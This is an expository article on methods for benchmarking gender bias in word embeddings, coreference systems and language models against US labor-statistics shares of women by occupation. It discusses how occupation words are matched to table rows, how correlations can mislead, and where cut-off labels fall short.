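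To study how often text mentions a worker's gender, Ju and colleagues needed the share of women for each of their job words. For "attendant", they merged several rows, including flight attendants, parking attendants, transportation service attendants, and the row that covers both dining room attendants and bartender helpers. They used police officers for "sheriff" and chief executives for "CEO". In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) compared the genders of fictional workers in model-written stories with the 2025 table. They paired 11 of their 15 job words with a closely matching row, three with broad groups, and "entrepreneur" with a stand-in.

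The next table shows some of these choices, each beside an alternative another researcher might have picked. All the shares are from the 2025 CPS table, including those for Ju and colleagues, who used an earlier edition.

| Word | Study | Match used | Women (percent) | Alternative | Women (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attendant | Ju and colleagues | Four attendant rows, weighted | 43.5 | Same, plus entertainment attendants | 45.2 |
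| Sheriff | Ju and colleagues | Police officers | 16.4 | Supervisors of police and detectives | 16.6 |
| Entrepreneur | Gadhia and colleagues | Managers, all other | 37.7 | Chief executives | 33.0 |
| Scientist | Gadhia and colleagues | Life, physical, and social science (broad group) | 49.4 | Life and physical scientists with a published share | 43.8 |
| Teacher | Gadhia and colleagues | Education, training, and library (broad group) | 74.4 | Five teacher rows, weighted | 74.0 |
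| Doctor | Gadhia and colleagues | Other physicians | 41.7 | All four physician rows | 38.8 to 43.0 |

Most of the alternative rows would change the reference value very little. Police officers and their supervisors have almost the same share of women, so the rough match for "sheriff" makes little difference.

The merged figure for "attendant", 43.5 percent women, is also far from the figure for most attendants' specific jobs. Flight attendants are 74.1 percent women and parking attendants 20.7 percent. A model that writes every flight attendant as a woman and every parking attendant as a man could come out near 43.5 percent overall and look unbiased. Ju and colleagues had little choice but to use a merged figure because they were counting a bare word in a large body of text. For a model's stories, it would be better to name the kind of attendant in the prompt.

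The share of women for "scientist" changes by almost six points depending on which rows it is matched to. About 30 percent of the workers in the broad group are technicians and research assistants, and the group also includes psychologists, economists and urban planners. The five rows of life and physical scientists with published shares are together 43.8 percent women. The table suppresses the shares for six smaller rows, so the share for all eleven could be anywhere from 36.9 to 52.6 percent. The broad group is a defensible match, but not clearly the best one.

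"Entrepreneur" has no good match because the table sorts people by the kind of work they do, and the survey records separately whether they work for themselves. The owner of a small bakery might be in the row for bakers, food service managers or chief executives. Most people in "Managers, all other" are probably employees.

The prompts of Gadhia and colleagues raise a further problem that a better row would not solve. Each profile combines an occupation with an education, and half specify that the person has not attended university. The table has no breakdown by education, so they compare a doctor without a university education with the same row as any other doctor, although the United States has almost no doctors without one. Teachers without a degree probably work mostly in preschools and tutoring, where the share of women is higher than average. Every detail in the prompt that narrows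 down the worker affects the match, not just the job title.

Some of the matches by Ju and colleagues are harder to judge, because their appendix lists a share for each word but not the rows behind it. The BLS prints one decimal place, so their 88.09 percent for "nurse" must come from merging rows, while their 42.00 percent for "cleaner" probably comes from a single row. The most likely source for "cleaner" is the broad group for cleaning and maintenance, which was at 41.3 percent in 2025. It is not the row for janitors or the one for housekeepers, which they give as 40.2 and 88.1 percent.

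The figure for "driver" appears to have the same origin. Ju and colleagues give 21.8 percent, close to the 21.5 percent that the 2025 table shows for all transportation and material moving occupations, a group that includes airline pilots, warehouse laborers and people who pack boxes by hand. Merging the six rows for bus, truck, taxi, shuttle and other motor vehicle drivers gives 12.6 percent in 2025. If the figure for "driver" does come from the broader group, it is about nine points too high.

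### Two words that share a row

The opposite problem occurs when the table is coarser than the vocabulary. "Accountants and auditors" is one row, so Ju and colleagues give both "accountant" and "auditor" 58.8 percent. They also give "CEO" and "chief" the same 29.2 percent. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) combines the table with a set of stereotype ratings, which are people's estimates of how female or male each occupation is. The ratings have separate entries for "writer" and "author", but the table has only "Writers and authors", so the paper keeps both words and matches them to that row.

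When two jobs share a row, as accountants and auditors do, the table doesn't show any difference between their sex ratios. If auditors are more often men than accountants are, a model that reflects this will seem wrong about both. This limits how high the model's correlation with the table can be, and the limit depends on the other jobs on the list.

Until 2019, marketing managers and sales managers shared a row in the table. In 2025, women were 59.4 percent of marketing managers and 33.2 percent of sales managers, and a shared row would put both at about 47.4 percent. A model that reproduced the true shares perfectly would then have a correlation of 0.95 with the table across carpenters, nurses, marketing managers and sales managers. The correlation would be this high because the shares for carpenters and nurses are so far apart that the mismatch for the two managers hardly matters. With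 lawyers (42.9 percent) and editors (63.2 percent) in place of carpenters and nurses, the same model's correlation would drop to 0.65.

Ties have little effect on the score when a list is long and includes both extremes. The 37 words with listed shares in Ju and colleagues range from 3.5 to 94.8 percent, and only two pairs have the same figure. Chen and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which measures how far two lists put the occupations in the same order. Tied words have no order in the table, so even a perfect model falls slightly short of the maximum of 1. With 106 occupations there are 5,565 pairs, so fifty tied pairs would lower the highest possible score only to about 0.995. Ties alone therefore cannot explain why Chen and colleagues found that models follow the ratings more closely than the table.

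Matching two job titles to the same row also counts the same evidence twice. If sampling error makes the row for writers and authors seven points too high, the benchmark figures for "writer" and "author" are both seven points too high, and an analysis that treats them as two independent data points will overstate its precision. The simplest remedy is to average the model's results for the two words and compare that average with the row.

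Sometimes one of the words matched to a row does not belong there. In the Reddit comments that Ju and colleagues analyzed, "female" accounts for 69 percent of the gender adjectives attached to "CEO" but 41 percent of those attached to "chief". Police chiefs and fire chiefs are not chief executives, so the two words probably need different references.

### Automatic matching and gendered job titles

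Researchers can easily match a few dozen job titles by hand, but they may use a language model to match thousands. Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter showed in *Mind the Gap* (2025) that the model's match can depend on whether the title is masculine or feminine. They studied German, in which most job titles have both forms, such as "Autor" and "Autorin" for a male and a female author.

In one study, researchers used a 2019 telephone survey of 1,415 adults in Germany, in which professional coders had assigned each person's job to one of the 1,286 categories of the German occupational classification. They found 39 job titles that occurred in both a masculine and a feminine form. They then tested five embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers that are similar when the texts have similar meanings. For each title, each model picked the five categories whose official descriptions,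 typical tasks or example titles were most similar to it. The researchers tried seven combinations of these reference texts.

Between 54 and 82 percent of the pairs received different sets of five categories, depending on the model and the reference text. The suggestions for "Autor" included composer and publishing manager, while those for "Autorin" included editor and notary. The first suggestion was the same for both, but three of the five differed.

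This is a strict test, since one different category out of five counts as a difference. The study also did not include gender-neutral titles, such as "Lehrkraft" for a teacher, or other small changes of wording, so part of the difference may come from the models' general sensitivity to spelling. In practice, it matters more whether the list contained the right category, and the evidence of gender bias on that measure is weaker. OpenAI's model included the correct category about 62 percent of the time and did better with feminine titles, by as much as 18 points. But with 39 pairs, 18 points is seven titles, and it is the largest gap among 35 combinations of model and reference text. IBM's model included the correct category about 51 percent of the time and was mostly balanced. The other three models had gaps under 10 points, which changed direction from one reference text to another.

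English has relatively few gendered job titles, and the table often combines them, as in "Waiters and waitresses". But "policewoman", "hostess" and "maid" are still common, and an automatic matcher might send "policewoman" and "policeman" to different rows. The researcher would then use different shares of women as the benchmark for female and male characters in the same job. Making titles gender-neutral before matching them, or checking that both forms match the same row, would prevent this.

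A larger problem would arise if a statistical agency used such a model to code the survey answers. The model could put women and men who do the same work but give differently gendered job titles in different rows, making the sexes look more separated in the table than they are. A language model trained on similar text might share the coding model's associations, and would then seem to match the workforce better than it does.

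### What a paper has to publish

A reader can check a study's matching only if the paper gives, for each job word:

- the exact titles of the rows, with the number of workers and the share of women in each
- the method of combining them, including the weights and the treatment of suppressed rows
- a note on whether the match is a broad group or a stand-in
- the model's own share of women for the word, so that others can compare it with a different row

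The paper also needs to list the words it dropped, with reasons, and name the edition of the table it used. The edition is easy to get wrong. Ju and colleagues describe their data as the 2023 statistics and accessed it in late fall. If that was fall 2023, the latest annual table would have been for 2022, because the BLS cannot average a year before it ends. The edition matters for a word like "writer", since their figure is 57.3 percent women and the 2025 figure for writers and authors is 66.8 percent.

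Gadhia and colleagues come closest to this standard. They name the category for each of their 15 words and mark which matches are broad groups and which is a stand-in, so readers can test their main comparison with other matches. They found that the models assumed more women than the table shows in all but the most male-dominated occupations. The alternatives above would lower the reference share of women by 5.6 points for "scientist", 4.7 for "entrepreneur" and 0.4 for "teacher", and raise it by at most 1.3 points for "doctor". The models' surplus of women would grow for the first three words and could shrink only slightly for "doctor", so these four matches do not explain the result.

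## Word embeddings and the share of women in each occupation

The best-known early comparisons between the table and software trained on text used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers, usually about 300. One common method for learning the numbers, GloVe, counts how often each pair of words occurs close together, for example within ten words, across billions of words of text. It then adjusts the lists until multiplying any two of them together gives roughly the logarithm of that pair's count, after a correction for how common each word is. Another method, word2vec, adjusts the numbers to better predict which words occur near a given word. With either method, words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar lists.

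A list of numbers can be treated as a vector, an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. Cosine similarity measures how closely two arrows point in the same direction, whatever their length:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) ÷ (length of x × length of y)

An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24 ÷ (5 × 5) = 0.96. The cosine of two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If "nurse" has a higher cosine with "she" than with "he", the embedding associates nurses with women, which is gender typicality in text.

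In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) compared such associations with people's judgments instead of employment figures. They took a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles and measured how far each occupation word lay along the direction from "he" to "she". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the female end, and maestro and skipper at the male end. Ten US crowd workers judged whether each occupation was stereotypically female, male or neutral, including homemaker, which has no figure in the table. The embedding's ordering of the occupations and the crowd's had a rank correlation of 0.51.

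### The factual association test

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, used the table itself. Most of their paper, published in *Science*, adapts a psychological test that measures how quickly people pair ideas such as "female" and "family". For occupations they devised the word-embedding factual association test, which compares associations in an embedding with a measured fact about the world. Each occupation word w gets a score:

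s(w) = (mean cosine of w with the female words − mean cosine of w with the male words) ÷ standard deviation of the cosines of w with all the words in both lists

The female words were "female", "woman", "girl", "sister", "she", "her", "hers" and "daughter", and the male words were their counterparts. A linear regression then tested whether the scores predicted the share of women in each occupation.

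This example uses invented three-number vectors and two words per list. The female words are "woman" (1, 0, 0) and "she" (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the male words are "man" (0, 1, 0) and "he" (0.6, 0.8, 0). The vector for "nurse", also invented, has a mean cosine of 0.948 with the female words and 0.540 with the male words. Dividing the difference, 0.408, by the standard deviation of the four cosines, 0.275, gives a score of 1.5.

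| Invented vector | woman | she | man | he | Difference of means | Standard deviation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse (0.96, 0.28, 0) | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.408 | 0.275 | 1.5 |
| Librarian (0.48, 0.14, 0.87) | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 0.204 | 0.137 | 1.5 |
| Carpenter (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.94 | −0.408 | 0.275 | −1.5 |

"Librarian" leans toward the female words only half as much as "nurse" but gets the same score, because its standard deviation is also half as large. The score reflects how cleanly a word separates the two lists, not the size of the gap between them. With lists of equal length, it always lies between −2 and 2.

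Caliskan and colleagues used a GloVe embedding pretrained on 840 billion words of web text. The scores of 50 occupation words had a correlation of 0.90 with the shares of women in those occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table for 2015. If the 50 words are treated as a random sample of occupations, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.83 to 0.94. They repeated their analyses with the Google News embedding, and the occupations' scores in the two embeddings had a correlation of 0.88.

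### How the 50 occupation words were chosen

The embedding had vectors only for single words, but many occupation names in the table are longer. Caliskan and colleagues therefore shortened each name to one word for a wider category, so that "chemical engineer" became "engineer", and dropped the occupations they could not shorten this way. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), an earlier draft of the paper, calls the result the 50 "most relevant" occupations but does not explain how relevance was judged.

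The supplement to the published paper lists the words but not the table rows they were matched to. Some are easy to match, such as "carpenter", "plumber" and "receptionist". Others, such as "worker", "specialist", "officer" and "practitioner", could match many rows. "Pathologist" probably comes from speech-language pathologists, most of whom are women, but in ordinary text the word usually means a doctor who examines tissue. An embedding has one vector for all the meanings of a word, so a mismatch like this would normally lower the correlation. The correlation still reached 0.90, which suggests that the pattern is strong, though a different list of occupations could give a noticeably different figure.

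### A century of census data

Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2018) asked in *Word embeddings quantify 100 years of gender and ethnic stereotypes* whether embeddings also track changes in the workforce over time. They used the Google News embedding for the present day and a separate embedding for each decade from 1910 to 1990, trained on Google Books and a collection of historical American English.

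The Current Population Survey (CPS) does not go back to 1910, so Garg and colleagues used census records from IPUMS. These differ from the CPS table in several ways:

- The census takes place once a decade, not every year. There was no census in 2015, so the shares for that year presumably come from the American Community Survey, which IPUMS distributes alongside the census records.
- IPUMS recodes every year's occupations into the categories of 1950. This makes the decades comparable, but newer jobs have to go into older or residual categories.
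- Censuses before 1940 recorded people's usual occupation, whether or not they were working at the time. The CPS counts people by what they did in one particular week.

The researchers then matched the categories to single words by hand. Chemical and electrical engineers both became "engineer", and chemists counted under both "chemist" and "scientist". They also left out words with a second meaning, such as "conductor".

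For each occupation they calculated the percentage of women minus the percentage of men, which for registered nurses in the 2025 table would be 87.3 − 12.7 = 74.6. Their measure of association uses distances instead of cosines. They averaged the vectors of the words for women into one vector, did the same for men, and calculated:

embedding bias = distance from the occupation to the men's average − distance from the occupation to the women's average

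A positive value means the occupation is closer to the words for women. Garg and colleagues found that a version based on cosines gave nearly the same results, with correlations above 0.95 in most cases.

With the Google News embedding and the 2015 shares of women, r² was 0.499 (a correlation of about 0.71), so the embedding bias accounted for about half of the variation in those shares. A later review, *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, gives the correlation as 0.50, apparently by mistaking r² for r. The fit was much weaker in the historical embeddings, with an r² as low as 0.123 in one decade (a correlation of about 0.35).

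Garg and colleagues put more weight on how stable the relationship was. A single regression line fitted to all decades had an r² of 0.236, and adding a separate term for each decade raised it only to 0.298. On average, occupations also moved closer to the words for women between the 1950s and 1990s, as women's share of them rose. But in every decade, even occupations with equal numbers of women and men were closer to the words for men.

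For the occupations that Bolukbasi and colleagues' crowd workers had rated, the ratings predicted the embedding bias better (r² = 0.655) than workforce shares did (r² = 0.452).

### What a correlation leaves out

A correlation of 0.90 means that the occupations fall in nearly the same order in the embedding as in the workforce, with roughly proportional gaps between them. Predictions for single occupations can still be inaccurate. If the share of women has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across occupations, predictions will typically miss by about 13 points at a correlation of 0.90 and by about 21 points at 0.71.

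Nor can a correlation show whether the associations are stronger or weaker than in the workforce. Here are four occupations and three invented models:

| Women in the workforce (percent) | Model that exaggerates | Model that understates | Model with more women throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 35 | 30 |
| 40 | 35 | 45 | 50 |
| 60 | 65 | 55 | 70 |
| 80 | 95 | 65 | 90 |

All three models' estimates of the share of women in each occupation have a correlation of exactly 1 with the workforce shares, although the first model exaggerates the differences between occupations, the second understates them, and the third overestimates the share of women in every occupation by ten percentage points.

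Another limitation of embeddings is that they do not produce percentages. A score of 1.5 cannot be too high or too low for an occupation that is 87.3 percent women, because the two numbers have no common unit. Caliskan and colleagues warn that distances between word vectors have no intuitive interpretation, and say that their conclusions do not depend on one.

Converting scores into percentages with a regression does not solve the problem, because the conversion is fitted to the workforce data. In their preprint, Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) equate an embedding bias of −0.05 with a workforce that is about 12 percent women. If newspapers doubled every occupation's lean toward women or men, and the embedding bias doubled with it, the regression would halve the number of percentage points per unit of bias, and the results would not show the exaggeration.

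### Criticisms of the association measures

For the rest of their paper, Caliskan and colleagues used a test that compares two sets of words, such as math words and arts words. In the main published criticism of that test, *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019) proved that it can find a bias where there is none. In GloVe and word2vec, more frequent words have longer vectors. Cosine similarity divides by length, so a word that is neutral between "male" and "female" in the text gets equal cosines with both only if those two words are equally common.

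They also showed that when each set contains a single word, the measured effect is always the largest possible in one direction or the other. "Door" came out significantly more male than "curtain" when they used "masculine" and "feminine" as the gender words, but significantly more female when they used "woman" and "man".

These results are a stronger argument against reading the factual association test's scores as amounts of bias than against its correlation of 0.90. The test compares each occupation with sixteen gender words, so the single-word problem does not arise. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that common pairs such as "man" and "woman" appear about equally often in most texts. Any remaining difference in frequency would probably push most occupations' scores in the same direction, which affects the level of the scores more than their order.

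As a replacement, Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed the relational inner product association. For one pair of gender words, it is:

association of w = w · (man − woman) ÷ length of (man − woman)

The dot denotes the dot product, which is the numerator of the cosine formula. The measure avoids the frequency problem because it does not divide by the length of each gender word's vector. For word2vec, it also has a direct counterpart in the training text, based on how often the occupation occurs near "man" relative to "woman", so researchers can check whether the embedding exaggerates the gender association in that text.

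They tested this on Wikipedia, averaging over ten pairs of gender words. Negative values mean a female association. "Nurse" scored −0.190 in the text and −1.047 in the embedding, while "doctor" went from −0.135 to −0.059. Across 68 words from stereotyped analogies, the average strength of the association rose from 0.253 to 0.450. Across 200 randomly chosen neutral words, it hardly changed. They suggest that an embedding also brings together words that share neighbors, even if the words seldom occur together.

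A zero on the text measure means that an occupation occurs near male and female words in proportion to how common those words are overall, not that half its workers are women. If "man" is twice as common as "woman" in a text, an occupation that occurs near "man" twice as often as near "woman" scores zero.

*Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports a test of the replacement measure and three others on 230 occupation words. With all four, an occupation often switched from female to male, or the reverse, when its word was made plural or capitalized. A researcher who compares "nurses" instead of "nurse" with the table might therefore get a different result, even though the occupation is the same.

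Researchers also disagree over whether to use embeddings or count words. Bolukbasi and colleagues argued that counts mislead because people mention what is unusual; for example, "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse". *Measuring Societal Biases from Text Corpora with Smoothed First-Order Co-occurrence* (2018) argues for counting, and proposes an improved method that correlated better than embedding similarity with US labor statistics, including the 2015 shares for 96 occupations. This argument assumes that gender associations in text mirror the workforce, so a measure chosen for its agreement with labor statistics is a poor tool for finding out whether text departs from the workforce.

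### Embeddings and occupation statistics since 2018

Later work has reused the methods and data of the 2017 and 2018 studies, although current language models write whole texts in which researchers can count the women and men instead. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) applied the same idea to official UK statistics and found a correlation of 0.57 across 62 occupations. *Relating Word Embedding Gender Biases to Gender Gaps* (Friedman, Schmer-Galunder and colleagues, 2019) compared embeddings with wider measures of inequality, such as pay gaps, across countries and US states. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) reused the BLS shares from Caliskan and colleagues to follow gender bias through the training of a language model. Ju and colleagues used an embedding measure to estimate how people perceive occupations and found that the estimates were similar to the BLS shares but not the same.

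Counting people in generated text also shows differences in level that a correlation would not, such as the surplus of women that Gadhia and colleagues found in most occupations.

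## Pronoun test sets that take their labels from the table

The embedding studies compare a score for each occupation with its share of women. Researchers have also used the table to build tests with right and wrong answers. These test coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. In "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", "he" means the physician, since someone with too many clients hires help. If "she" replaces "he", the answer is still the physician. A program that gets the "he" version right but picks the secretary in the "she" version has used the pronoun's gender as a clue to the job.

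To see whether such errors follow a pattern, a researcher has to choose which pronoun to treat as expected for each occupation. Two test sets from 2018 base this choice on the CPS table.

### WinoBias

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, chose 40 occupation words and took the share of women in each from the 2017 table. The shares range from 2 percent for carpenters to 95 percent for secretaries. They labeled an occupation female if most of its workers were women and male otherwise, which gave 20 of each. A sentence is pro-stereotypical if the pronoun's gender matches the label of the occupation it refers to, and anti-stereotypical if it does not. Physicians were 38 percent women, so the "he" version above is pro-stereotypical and the "she" version is anti-stereotypical.

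The set has 3,160 sentences, half for development and half for testing. Readers need some knowledge of the world to tell whom the pronoun refers to in Type 1 sentences, like the one about the physician, but grammar is enough in Type 2 sentences. For example, "him" cannot mean the secretary in "The secretary called the physician and told him about a new patient".

Zhao and colleagues tested three coreference systems of the time: a set of hand-written rules from Stanford, a statistical system from Berkeley and a neural network from the University of Washington. They scored each with F1, which combines the proportion of a system's links that are correct with the proportion of the correct links that it finds. These are the results on the development half, with gaps calculated before rounding:

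| System | Type 1, pro | Type 1, anti | Gap | Type 2, pro | Type 2, anti | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 76.7 | 37.5 | 39.2 | 50.5 | 29.2 | 21.3 |
| Statistical | 66.7 | 56.0 | 10.6 | 73.0 | 57.4 | 15.7 |
| Neural | 76.0 | 49.4 | 26.6 | 88.7 | 75.2 | 13.5 |

The six gaps average 21.1 points. Part of the cause was the systems' training text, in which over 80 percent of the entities that gendered pronouns referred to were male. Zhao and colleagues retrained the neural system on the original text plus a gender-swapped copy, and replaced its word embeddings with debiased ones. These changes shrank its gaps to 1.1 and 2.1 points and lowered its score on ordinary text by only 1.4 points.

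A system passes WinoBias if it is equally accurate on both kinds of sentence. A system that guessed at random would also pass, so the gap in accuracy means little without the accuracy itself. WinoBias uses the table only to sort the sentences into two groups. The target gap is zero whether an occupation is 2 percent women or 48 percent, so the score cannot show whether a system's associations are stronger than those in the workforce.

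How the sentences are sorted depends on which titles in the table the occupation words are matched to. Zhao and colleagues list "attendant" at 76 percent women, close to the figure for flight attendants, and "cleaner" at 89 percent, the same as "housekeeper". If they had merged several attendant rows and matched "cleaner" to janitors, both words would have become male occupations, and every sentence in which the pronoun refers to one of them would have switched groups.

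### Winogender and its two references

*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger et al., 2018) introduced a similar set called Winogender. Each sentence mentions only one occupation and one other participant. In one pair, a paramedic performs CPR on a passenger "even though she knew it was too late" or "even though she was already dead". "She" is the paramedic in the first sentence and the passenger in the second.

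The 60 occupations come mostly from the list that Caliskan and colleagues used for embeddings. Each occupation has two sentence templates, two versions of the participant (a specific one such as "the passenger", or just "someone") and three pronouns ("she", "he" and "they"), which makes 720 sentences. Ten crowd workers answered each one, and the majority gave the intended answer for 718 sentences, so the sentences are easy for people.

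Rudinger and colleagues then tested three systems of the same types as in the WinoBias study. Changing "he" to "she" changed the answer in 68 percent of pairs for the rule-based system, 28 percent for the statistical one and 13 percent for the neural one. For each occupation they calculated:

preference = (percentage of female pronouns linked to the occupation) − (percentage of male pronouns linked to it)

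A system that ignores gender gets a score of 0 for every occupation. The researchers compared these preferences with the share of women in the BLS figures for 2015 and with gender counts for English nouns that Bergsma and Lin had compiled from 85 gigabytes of web news. In those counts, 9.2 percent of mentions of "doctor" are female. All three systems used the counts as an input.

| Reference | Rules | Statistical | Neural |
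|---|---|---|---|
| Gender counts from news text | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| BLS shares | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The rule-based system's preferences clearly follow text more closely than the workforce, as expected for a program that looks up the text counts directly. For the neural system, the difference between 0.35 and 0.31 means little, because the 95 percent intervals overlap heavily (about 0.11 to 0.56 and 0.06 to 0.52, treating the 60 occupations as a random sample).

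The two references have a correlation of 0.67, but women's share of mentions in the news text is lower than their share of workers for most occupations. "Manager" is an extreme case, where 38.5 percent of workers were women according to the BLS, 5.18 percent of mentions of the word were female, and none of the three systems predicted any female managers. Rudinger and colleagues attribute the systems' result to the task, which requires choosing one person for each pronoun, so a leaning in the data can become an all-or-nothing answer.

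An analysis that used only labels would miss the disagreement over managers, because the occupation is labelled male at both 38.5 and 5.18 percent female. Rudinger and colleagues used labels for one result. They called a sentence a "gotcha" if the pronoun does not match the occupation's majority sex, as when a librarian helps a child choose a book "because he liked to encourage reading". They used the same 50 percent cut-off to mark sentences in which the pronoun refers to the other participant. The neural system's accuracy with female pronouns was 50.8 percent on ordinary sentences and 36.7 percent on gotchas.

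*WinoPron* (Gautam, Steuer and colleagues, 2024) reports that 89 of the 120 templates use "he" or "she" as a subject and only 4 use "him" or "her" as an object. Some paired templates also differ before the pronoun, which can give away the answer. The paper introduces a larger, corrected set with equal numbers of subject, object and possessive pronouns, and nine systems scored on average 10 F1 points lower on it than on the original. A system's gender bias could also differ between "him" and "his" for the same occupation, so a single figure for "male pronouns" may combine quite different results.

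### Ambiguous sentences and the models of 2023

Kotek, Dockum and Sun (2023), in *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models*, used sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people, such as "the doctor phoned the nurse because she was late". Each of their 15 sentences pairs an occupation that people see as male with one that they see as female, according to published stereotype ratings rather than the table. Swapping the two occupations and the pronoun gave 60 versions. They gave each version three times to four language models released in 2023, which they do not name.

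The models pointed out the ambiguity only 5 percent of the time and otherwise picked one of the two people. They were 6.8 times more likely to choose the stereotypically female occupation when the pronoun was "she", and 3.4 times more likely to choose the stereotypically male one when it was "he". As a check, the researchers added names, as in "Mary, the doctor, phoned John, the nurse". The models then chose the person whose name matched the pronoun 97 to 99 percent of the time, even when this went against the stereotype, so they were able to do the task itself.

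Kotek and colleagues correlated how often the models chose each occupation with the BLS shares and with the ratings. For "he", Kendall's tau was 0.67 with the ratings and 0.50 with the BLS shares, and for "she" it was 0.49 and 0.46. With 30 occupations, the standard error of each figure is roughly 0.1, so the two figures for "she" are indistinguishable, and those for "he" are modest evidence that the models' choices match the ratings more closely than the BLS shares.

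In sentences with "she", the models exaggerated the imbalance in the workforce, choosing female occupations more often than the share of women in them would suggest and male occupations less often. Kotek and colleagues found no similar effect for "he".

The share of women in an occupation is not quite the right benchmark for a choice between two people, though. Suppose the pronoun is equally likely to refer to either person, and each person's sex depends only on the workforce shares. Then:

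chance that "she" is the nurse = nurses' share ÷ (nurses' share + doctors' share)

In 2025, women made up 87.3 percent of registered nurses and 41.7 percent of "Other physicians", so the chance that "she" refers to the nurse is 87.3 ÷ 129.0, or about 68 percent. A model that picked the nurse in 87 percent of the "she" sentences would exceed this benchmark by 19 points, even though its rate would match the table's share of women among nurses. The chance that "he" refers to the doctor is 58.3 ÷ 71.0, or 82 percent.

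A model that always gave the more likely answer would choose the nurse every time, even if it estimated the chance at only 68 percent. The results therefore show that the models used gender to decide, but they are weaker evidence that the models' associations are more extreme than the gender split in the workforce. Measuring those associations would require the probabilities that a model assigns to the two answers.

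After each answer, Kotek and colleagues asked whether the pronoun could refer to the other person instead. Three models accepted this in 64 to 85 percent of cases, and one did in 26 percent. The researchers also sorted the models' explanations into types, such as sentence context, grammar and gender. Between 6 and 16 percent of each model's explanations were explicitly based on gender, for example that the nurse was the only woman in the sentence.

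Some of the models' explanations could not have been the real reason for their answers. In a sentence about a teaching assistant and a professor, one model matched "he" to the professor and "she" to the teaching assistant. Both times its explanation was that the pronoun refers to the closest noun, although the professor was closer in both. Because a model's explanations are unreliable, testing whether it relies on stereotypes requires comparing its answers across versions of a sentence.

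### What a cut-off removes

Replacing a percentage with a label discards most of what the table measures. The WinoBias list labels salespeople (48 percent women) male and editors (52 percent) female, although they differ by only four points. Salespeople have the same label as carpenters (2 percent), who are 46 points lower.

Some researchers avoid this by adding a neutral category. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) studied whether a biased writing assistant affects what students write. In the study, 123 undergraduates wrote career plans for a fictional graduate whose biography varied only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some with a neutral assistant, and some with an assistant instructed to suggest stereotypical careers. The researchers matched each recommended career to a row of the BLS table and labeled it female if more than 60 percent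 of its workers are women, male if more than 60 percent are men, and neutral otherwise.

Applying both rules to rows of the 2025 table gives these labels:

| Row | Women (percent) | Majority rule | 60 percent rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricians | 3.5 | Male | Male |
| Chief executives | 33.0 | Male | Male |
| Managers, all other | 37.7 | Male | Male |
| Emergency medical technicians | 40.9 | Male | Neutral |
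| Other physicians | 41.7 | Male | Neutral |
| Lawyers | 42.9 | Male | Neutral |
| Postsecondary teachers | 52.3 | Female | Neutral |
| Secondary school teachers | 56.5 | Female | Neutral |
| Marketing managers | 59.4 | Female | Neutral |
| Budget analysts | 60.3 | Female | Female |
| Editors | 63.2 | Female | Female |
| Registered nurses | 87.3 | Female | Female |

Under the 60 percent rule, doctors are neutral, so the doctor and the nurse, the standard pair in tests of gender bias, no longer have opposite labels. In the WinoBias list itself, six of the 40 occupations would become neutral: analysts, managers, supervisors, salespeople, editors and designers. A system with a gap of 10 points on sentences about the other 34 occupations and no gap on sentences about these six would have an overall gap of only about 8.5 points.

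The neutral category prevents some errors. The share of women among postsecondary teachers has a sampling margin of about 3.5 points, which is too wide to tell whether most of them are women, but the majority rule still has to label them male or female. Occupations can also fall close to the 60 percent rule's cutoffs, however. Marketing managers are labeled neutral and budget analysts female, although their shares of women differ by 0.9 points and the margin for budget analysts is more than ten points. Lawyers were 36.4 percent women in 2019, which made them male under the rule, and they are now neutral.

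The cut-off can also determine a study's result. Hossain and colleagues measured the percentage of plans in which the career's label matches the graduate's gender, counting neutral careers as non-matches. Suppose half the graduates were men and an assistant treated men and women alike by recommending law to everyone. Under the majority rule, law is labelled male, so only the men's plans would match and the score would be 50 percent. Under the 60 percent rule, law is neutral, so the same advice would score zero.

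Hossain and colleagues checked for this by repeating the analysis with cut-offs of 55 and 65 percent. The score for students with the biased assistant was 78.6 percent (33 of 42 plans) at the 55 percent cut-off and 71.4 percent (30 of 42) at the original and 65 percent cut-offs. It was significantly higher than in the other two groups at all three cut-offs, so their conclusion does not depend on which one is used. Gadhia and colleagues used a majority rule to select occupations for their stories, but compared the models' output with the percentages. A study that has a number for each occupation, such as the Winogender preferences, can avoid the problem by keeping the percentages.

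### Results for recent models

The 2018 scores are for systems that few people use now, and the four models from 2023 are also out of date. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan ran WinoBias on two OpenAI models for the AI Snake Oil blog post *Quantifying ChatGPT’s gender bias*. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 34 percent of anti-stereotypical questions and 12 percent of stereotypical ones. GPT-4 was wrong on 26 percent and 8 percent, respectively.

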